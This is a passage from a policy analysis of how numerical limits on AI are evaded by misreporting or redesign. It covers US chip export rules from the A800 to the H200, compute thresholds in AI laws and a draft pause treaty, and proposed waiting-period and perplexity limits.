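Companies therefore manipulated the research spending on their tax returns but apparently left the sales figure alone. Other people kept records of sales, but mostly only the company knew whether a manager's trip had anything to do with research. If a regulator can choose what to count, it should prefer a quantity that someone outside the company also records, or one that the company has its own reasons to report accurately.

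Companies also relabel more when they have more to gain. In the economists' simulations of a program with a 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share of research by almost ten percentage points. Audits reduce relabeling. Chen and colleagues argue that a threshold with an application process helps auditors, because they can concentrate on fewer companies than if every company claimed an ordinary tax credit. The companies bunched just above the threshold are a good place to start.

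Under a pause, AI developers would want to stay below a limit instead of above it, so they would bunch just under it. Some would have complied honestly, and others would have left something out of the total.

### The performance score for AI chips

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department released a rule that required licenses for sending the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would refuse most applications. The requirement for chips took effect two weeks later, on October 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

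- **Performance:** a score of at least 4,800.
- **Links:** the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.

The score is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A bit is a 0 or 1, and a number stored in 16 bits is more precise than one stored in 8. Most AI chips work faster at lower precision, so multiplying by the number of bits puts operations at different precisions on one scale.

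Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

With 8-bit numbers the chip performs 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. That score is only 4% above the limit of 4,800, and the chip's links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. The bureau probably set both limits with this chip in mind.

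The bureau takes a chip's speed from the highest figure its maker claims in a manual or brochure. The maker is the company being regulated, but it would lose customers if it understated the chip's speed, and any buyer could test the chip. This makes the score hard to understate, so it is more like the Chinese companies' sales than their research spending.

### The A800 and H800

In November 2022, about a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced a chip for China called the A800. It had the same score as the A100, but its links carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The rule required a license only for chips that reached both the score and link-speed thresholds, so the A800 didn't need one. The rule also covered any chip that somebody could reprogram to reach 600, so Nvidia had to limit the links in a way that customers couldn't undo.

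Slower links matter because training a large model takes many chips working at once and constantly exchanging partial results. The size of the slowdown depends on the job. Suppose that in each step of training, a group of A100s spends 80 milliseconds calculating and 20 milliseconds exchanging results. A800s would calculate just as fast but need 30 milliseconds for the exchange, so each step would take 110 milliseconds instead of 100. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chips calculate and exchange results at the same time.

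Nvidia's next chip, the H100, exceeded the limit by more. It performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. In 2023 Nvidia sold a version for China, the H800, which also needed no license. It calculated just as fast on the 16-bit numbers used in AI training, but Nvidia cut the speed of its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

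| Chip | Score | Links (gigabytes per second) | License needed under the 2022 rule | License needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |

### Misreporting a number and redesigning the product

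Nvidia's A800 really had slower links, and the published rule allowed companies to sell it. This kind of redesign is compliance, although people often call it evasion. Nvidia did not misreport anything, so an auditor who checked every A800 would have found nothing wrong.

The two problems need different remedies. A regulator needs better audits, outside records or heavier penalties to counter misreporting, but only a different limit could have stopped the A800.

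Redesign also tests whether the regulator limited the right thing. If it did, the redesigned product can no longer do what the regulator was worried about. The A800 and H800 showed that the link condition was a poor choice. The bureau later wrote, without naming them, that it had learned of chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" that the first rule did not control.

A company that misreports its costs is doing something like renaming a research project, because the work stays the same. Redesigning a chip to meet export rules is closer to redirecting a project, because the product changes. But a research group redirects its work to suit a funder's purpose, while a chip designer only has to satisfy the rule's wording and will usually change as little as possible.

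### The 2023 repair

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022) gives October 17, 2023, as the release date of the revised rule, a year and ten days after the original. The revised rule was due to take effect on November 17, but in late October the government told Nvidia to apply it immediately to its most powerful data-center chips.

Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that the country's big internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By a common rule of thumb, this training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would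 ban training. The repair stopped new sales of these chips but did not affect the ones already in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link condition from the limits, although the bureau said in a reply to one commenter that it was keeping the condition. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a license, which covered both the A800 and the H800.

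The bureau also anticipated that a company could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each scoring less than 4,800, and sell them together. The new rule therefore added *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip scoring at least 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more.

For example, the A100 measures 826 square millimeters. Dividing it into three equal chips would give each an area of about 275 square millimeters and a score of 1,664. Each would have a density of about 6.05 (1,664 ÷ 275) and would still need a license. Dividing it into four would give each chip a score of 1,248, and none would need a license. A gap like this is hard to avoid, because a rule with no minimum score could cover ordinary electronics.

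For data-center chips of middling performance, the bureau created a lower tier. Sellers had to notify it before shipping them to China, and it had 25 days to object. A chip belonged in this tier in either of two cases:

1. Its score was at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and its density was at least 1.6 but less than 5.92.
2. Its score was at least 1,600, and its density was at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

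### The H20

Nvidia's next data-center chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just below 2,400. Nvidia made it from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with much of the arithmetic capacity turned off. Its density was therefore about 2.9, just below 3.2. The H20 fell just outside both cases, much as the Chinese companies bunched at a tax threshold, but the H20's figures were accurate.

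This time Nvidia's customers lost much more performance to the redesign. It took nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, so the chip was much worse for training large models. That training was the bureau's main concern in 2023, so the new limit worked by that standard.

But the bureau had not limited memory speed, and for some uses the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the rule, was better than the H100. The H20 could read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters when people use a trained model, because the chip has to read most of the model's parameters from memory to write each word or part of a word for a single user. If those parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H100 can do this at most 48 times a second and the H20 57 times.

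Running models also became more important after the bureau wrote the rule. Newer models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them partly by having them produce and score many attempts. The limit tracked the danger reasonably well in 2023 but less well by 2025, even though neither the rule nor the chip had changed.

In April 2025, almost 18 months after the 2023 rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. In July the government reversed its decision and assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

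### Licenses and rented chips

The reversal was a political choice that no formula could have prevented. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, has more memory, and scores more than three times the 4,800 limit. The limit still determined which chips needed a license, but the government was now willing to grant licenses.

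Officials who grant licenses can be under pressure, much like the agencies that judged their own virus research. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Few chips arrived at first, partly because China had its own import approvals. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each company's US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

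Keeping chips out of China does not necessarily stop Chinese companies from using them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one. A limit on chip performance cannot prevent this, because renting a chip does not change its performance score. A rule also has to cover who uses the chip and where it is, which is why proposals for a pause include tracking chips.

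After the 2022 rule, a commenter warned the bureau about rented computing. In October 2023 the bureau replied that it was also concerned and asked the public for suggestions. On November 16, 2026, it issued a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

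A similar argument arose over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sellers needed a license to supply these subsidiaries in any country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement, but reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. Their position has some support, since the 2023 rule already required licenses for some sales to foreign companies with a Chinese parent.

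### The case for numbers

Supporters of numerical limits can fairly say that these problems were easy to see. Anyone who read the 2022 rule and the A800's specifications could tell that the chip needed no license and work out what change to the rule would cover it. By contrast, officials and scientists still disagree about whether EcoHealth's experiments met the 2014 definition of risky virus research.

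| Gap | When it opened or officials acknowledged it | Official response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | October 2023 | 1 year |
| Fast memory (H20) | October 2023 | April 2025, reversed in July | 18 months |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2023 | November 2026 | 3 years |

The bureau closed the first gap fastest, by deleting one condition. Closing the third required a new kind of rule about customers and locations. Even the first fix took about a year, which is a long time in AI, although the H800 was on sale for only part of that year.

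A number must also be defined precisely before it is easy to check. Commenters complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation" and that the score could be calculated in several ways. The bureau agreed and rewrote the formula, although the A100 still scores 4,992.

Broader limits cover more products that the regulator doesn't care about. Once the link condition was gone, the rule also applied to Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card that scores about 5,300. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

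The 4090 D has a density of about 7.7 and would normally have needed a license, but the bureau had exempted chips that score less than 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The exemption kept the rule from covering more and more gaming hardware as chips improved. But it also made the need for a license depend partly on what the seller said chips in this range were for.

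## What current AI laws and pause proposals restrict

The US export rules limited the performance of chips, while the main AI laws set thresholds for the total computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, developers above each law's threshold have extra duties, such as publishing safety plans or reporting serious incidents, but none of these laws stops a developer from training a larger model.

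Several proposals would stop or slow AI development. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty the next month. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed people.

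| The rule refers to | Where the laws and proposals use it |
|---|---|
| A name | Only in the draft treaty's list of permitted training techniques |
| A stated purpose | The EU's exclusions for research and military use; the treaty's exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles; Anthropic's own promise to wait |
| An expected result | The 2025 statement; the treaty's restrictions on research |
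| A reported number | The three laws' thresholds; the treaty's limits on training; OpenAI's proposed measure |
| A quantity that outsiders measure | The treaty's limit on chips outside monitored facilities |

### One project under four thresholds

An invented project makes it easier to compare these definitions. Suppose a company plans to build a general-purpose model and expects to use:

- **8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for initial training**, or *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text.
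- **4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts.
- **3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for generating training data**, by running an existing model that writes practice problems and answers.

The total is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about five times what DeepSeek used for V3.

| Rule | What it counts | Project's total | Threshold | Above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
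| EU AI Act | All three | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Initial training and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | No |
| Draft treaty, initial training | Initial training | 8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Draft treaty, later training | Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | Yes |

The draft treaty would ban this project and California's law would not restrict it, regardless of what the company counts. Whether the EU's law restricts it does depend on what the company counts.

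### The three laws

Article 51 of the EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The project's initial training alone would fall below the threshold, but adding either of the other two items would put it above.

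The Act's preamble answers this particular question by counting the computing used for all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as initial training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Without that wording, the company could have called the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ordinary use of an old model. It might even have left out much of the reinforcement learning, since a large share of that computing usually goes into producing attempts rather than adjusting the model. If attempts took three quarters of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company could have reported 8 × 10²⁴ plus 1 × 10²⁴ and stayed just under the threshold.

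The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept an estimate of training compute that is accurate to within 30%. A company with a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ could therefore report 9.3 × 10²⁴ in good faith and fall below the threshold, but a 30% error is too small to bring a true total of 1.5 × 10²⁵ below it.

The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer above it may argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below it. The model must also be "general-purpose". Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. These judgments depend on what the model can do, so describing it differently would not help a developer much unless the evidence supported the new description.

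The Act's exclusions depend more on purpose. It does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If the company kept its model in-house and used it only for AI research, it could argue that the Act did not apply. These exclusions are reasonable for a product safety law, but a pause with the same exclusions would miss most of what it was meant to stop, because a company could keep making its internal models more capable as long as it sold nothing.

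California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", but the law does not mention data generation. This project falls below the threshold with or without it. A project seven times as large would use 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations without data generation and 1.05 × 10²⁶ with it, so whether the law applied would depend on whether data generation counted.

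New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same number. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing. The invented project's computing would have cost about $20 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and H100s running at 40% of full speed. So if the existing model that wrote the practice problems was a frontier model, the company would have had to explain why its project was not distillation. The governor and legislature later agreed on changes that brought the law closer to California's.

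### The draft treaty's limits on training

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, whatever the developer calls them, but not data generation, which changes no parameters. Any training of an existing model counts as *post-training* and is limited to 10²³ FLOP, less than is allowed for training a new model. The limit is lower because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Nobody can take back the downloaded copies, but a treaty could stop people from improving them much.

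Switching to lower-precision arithmetic would not help the company, because the draft counts the total number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

The definitions do not settle whether several post-training runs on one model add up, so the company might instead try dividing the work into smaller runs. It would need at least 40 runs to fit 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning under the limit. For every run above 10²² FLOP, it would have to declare the run in advance, hand over the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Keeping each run below that threshold would take at least 400 runs. Without access to a monitored facility, the company could use at most sixteen H100s, which would take about 16 years at full speed to complete the initial training alone.

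A project's description matters more when a company seeks an exception. The treaty's technical body could authorize "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities it considered safe, even above the 10²⁴ limit. A company might therefore present its model as a system for reading medical records. Inspectors would see the training data, so they could tell a narrow diagnostic program from a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model trained on an unusual amount of medical text would be harder to classify.

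For runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft also allows only techniques on an approved list. It forbids any unfamiliar technique until somebody approves it, so renaming a technique would not get around this rule, although it can get around a list of banned terms. Inspectors would still have to check that the code did what its name suggested.

### The draft treaty's limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do after three years what had previously taken 2.7 × 10²⁵. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

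1. Better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing required.
2. Methods of training across many scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as *controlled*, which means that governments allow and monitor it, or *prohibited*.

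The words "significantly" and "dramatically" have no numbers attached. Suppose the company's researchers find a way to get the same benefit from half as much reinforcement learning. The field as a whole usually takes seven to eight months to halve the computing it needs. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made a 7.2-fold saving. A lenient official could reasonably call the transformer's saving dramatic and the new method's routine. But four halvings could each pass as routine and together make a 16-fold saving, well beyond the transformer's. Scientists could divide up risky virus experiments in a similar way.

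The category of "training" is another weak point. The first item on the list refers to training methods, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters. But the commentary says the ban should also cover better algorithms for running finished models. A team that made a model more capable by organizing how it works through a problem would be restricted under the commentary, but could argue that the treaty's text does not cover this work.

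### "Superintelligence"

The October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It sets no compute limit. A law with the same wording would need precise definitions, which the statement did not need as a public appeal.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in their introduction as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but in their treaty text as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system might meet one definition and not the other, and nobody could safely test for the second. Whether the invented project counts as developing superintelligence would depend largely on what the company said it was for. Many AI companies openly aim to surpass people at all cognitive tasks, but a rival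 could run the same project and say it was making an office assistant.

The draft treaty presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the company intended, and the company could not use its stated purpose as a defense. Enforcement therefore relies mostly on the numerical limits, and the vague term "superintelligence" serves to explain why the treaty exists. The presumption is less helpful for enforcing the research restrictions, which have no numerical limits.

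### A waiting period for new models

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit instead. He worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better models that then build better ones. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

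This definition depends on which model generates the training data, regardless of how much compute the invented project uses. The rule does not apply if the company uses a model it released a year ago, but the company breaks the rule if it uses a much stronger model it finished last week, even though generating the data takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases.

Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed law voluntarily. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise not to apply each new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, finds 14 days almost laughably short. The promise is also worded more weakly than the law, because it covers research aimed at improving capabilities, while the law would cover using the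 model to enhance them. For example, the promise would let an engineer use the new model to speed up software for safety tests even if the same improvement made training faster, which the law might not allow.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's response, Lifland (2026) supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The group forecasts AI development, and in its model a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a similarly short delay for superintelligence, mainly because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the same forecasting model, so their result does not independently confirm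 the group's.

Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none was significantly better than its predecessor. A rule could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. The rule would still need an agreed test of capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

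The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research and development. It would also prefer to pause that research as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. A compute cap would avoid arguments about whether one model was significantly better than another. But companies also use their chips to serve customers, so someone would have to decide which work was research. The invented company might record its data generation as work for customers if both ran on the same machines. Chinese companies that reported travel and office costs as research had the opposite incentive, but the accounting problem is the same.

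### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles from Altman and Brockman. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of having no limits. The principles permit indefinite progress, one step at a time, but they could still stop a company that failed to meet the conditions for the next step.

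Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Language models predict text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possibility. To calculate perplexity for a short text:

1. Take the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, for example 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.
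2. Take the negative natural logarithm of each: 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22.
3. Average them to get the *loss*, which is about 0.77.
4. Raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power to get the perplexity, which is about 2.15.

Better predictions give a lower perplexity. A perplexity of 2.15 means the predictions were about as good as a blind choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of internal code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone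 in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

The limit might matter soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it will account for improvements in efficiency, such as a method that gets the same predictions from a third of the arithmetic. A model's perplexity score also doesn't depend on the project's name or purpose.

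### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit: it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

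Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 is much more capable because of the training that followed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, with similar losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

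In the hypothetical project, a perplexity limit would apply only to the result of the initial 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company could double its reinforcement learning without changing its official score. It could also move 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from initial training to reinforcement learning, which would keep total compute the same and probably make the loss look safer. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". The company would comply with the limit by redesigning its product, as Nvidia did with the A800.

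The company could also change the score without changing how well the model predicts text, because loss is an average per token and developers choose how to divide text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models predict the same document, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. A model whose developer divides the document into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one whose developer divides it into 1,200 has a loss of 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

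Companies could fix this by averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need to test on the same text. Each now uses its own private code, which may be easier or harder to predict than another company's, so Kaplan thinks people can compare the trends but not the levels. The shared text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't lower their loss by training on it. A company trying to stay under a limit would have little reason to do that, but it might make its model predict the text worse.

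These objections are stronger against perplexity alone than against Pachocki's full proposal, which was for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining them would make the result harder to manipulate, but the companies would have to decide what happens when the measures disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

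### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Most pause proposals try to protect research that makes AI safer, which is difficult because the same work often makes AI more useful. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". One of its best-known forms uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn models that only continued a text into successful commercial chatbots.

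If a compute limit exempted safety training, the invented company would have to divide its 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning between safety and other training. To stay under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP that didn't count data generation, it would need to classify just over half of that reinforcement learning as safety work. Some tasks would clearly belong in one category, but rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know an answer could belong in either, because honesty about mistakes makes a model both safer and better at programming.

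The draft treaty mostly judges research by its expected result. It would restrict a safer training method that also greatly reduced the computing required, whatever the researchers intended. This rule is harder to evade than a general exemption for safety research, but it could block work that a pause is supposed to allow time for. Anthropic's 14-day promise instead depends on the purpose of the research, since the company may use a new model immediately for research that isn't aimed at improving capabilities.

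This choice is reasonable because a company needs to study a new model to find out whether it is dangerous, and may want the model's help with safety research. But the company's own employees decide what the research is for. They could accurately describe a program that filters training data as a way to remove instructions for making weapons, then later use it to remove badly written text, which would make the next model more capable.

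A narrower exemption could list specific activities, such as testing the new model for dangerous behavior, and prohibit using the model's output to train other models. It would exclude some useful safety research, but it would also make it harder for researchers to relabel capability work to qualify. An inspector could at least check whether the output had been used in a training run.

### The defense of broad terms

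Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover tools like spellcheck. But they want the treaty to cover more than machine learning, and a precise description of today's methods could quickly become obsolete.

Proponents of the draft treaty cite American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information on the design of atomic weapons from the start, unless a commission released it. The commission could decide individual cases, so Congress did not have to predict every discovery. Under the draft treaty, officials would similarly interpret the boundaries of restricted research, answer researchers' questions and change the categories. This role matters for fairness as well as enforcement, because a scientist who could go to prison should be able to find out in advance whether an experiment is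 legal.

Numerical thresholds also need updating. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

The draft treaty allows much faster changes. If delay would create a security risk, its director-general could immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could block approval. If a Chinese company found a way to improve models without doing anything the treaty defines as training, the director-general could restrict the method within a day, but China could let the restriction expire a month later, as the United States could for an American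 company.

Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking dangerous models, to keep officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that governments need this power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature. If he is right, a more precise law would only move some of these disputes from the courts to the committee that chooses the measurements.

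## Detecting banned AI research whatever it is called

Inspectors can check what a project uses and produces instead of relying on its description. AI research needs chips, electricity, money and people, and it produces code and, if it succeeds, leads to a more capable model. Renaming a project changes none of these. But they are much easier to notice in a large training run than in the small experiments that lead to new methods, so inspectors who watched only the biggest data centers could miss much of the research that a pause was meant to stop.

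Scher catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, but deliberately does not specify which research the ban would cover. The catalog can therefore support many different agreements. But without a definition of the banned research, inspectors could learn a great deal about a group's work and still disagree about whether it was illegal.

### Large training runs and small experiments

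In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used for the paper that introduced each one. About half of the improvements needed fewer than eight H100 GPUs or their equivalent, and about half needed less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total.

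Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (8 × 989 trillion × 0.4). At that rate, 10²¹ FLOP takes nearly four days. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, takes 10,000 times as long, or about a century.

| | Experiments of 10²¹ FLOP | Training run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Time on eight H100s | 3.7 days | 100 years |
| H100s needed to finish within 100 days | 1 | About 2,900 |
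| Electricity for those chips and their servers | About 1.3 kilowatts | About 3.7 megawatts |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | About $1,400 | About $14 million |

The large run needs a data center, a substantial power connection and an approved budget. The small experiments use about as much power as a hair dryer. On the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, a group could finish the experiments in less than two days without exceeding any compute limit. Only the treaty's restrictions on research would make the experiments illegal. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

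The transformer, the most influential invention on the list, was also among those that needed the least compute. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 could repeat them in a little over a day. Another nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no arithmetic. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

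These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the researchers probably used more computing than Barnett counted, though researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical one will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a strict compute limit would then block more research than it would have in the past.

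### Testing new methods at scale

If researchers can only confirm that new methods work through large training runs, a hidden group would eventually need a cluster that inspectors could see. Scher cites engineers who report that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in bigger ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017. Most smaller improvements, such as better ways of adjusting the parameters, cut the computing needed by less than half.

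They then estimated how much progress each change could explain up to 2023, and the total was a 3,360-fold saving in computing. Switching to transformers and balancing model size and training data better accounted for about 1,300-fold of this. Everything else they included accounted for a factor of only 2.6. Much of the calculation is extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

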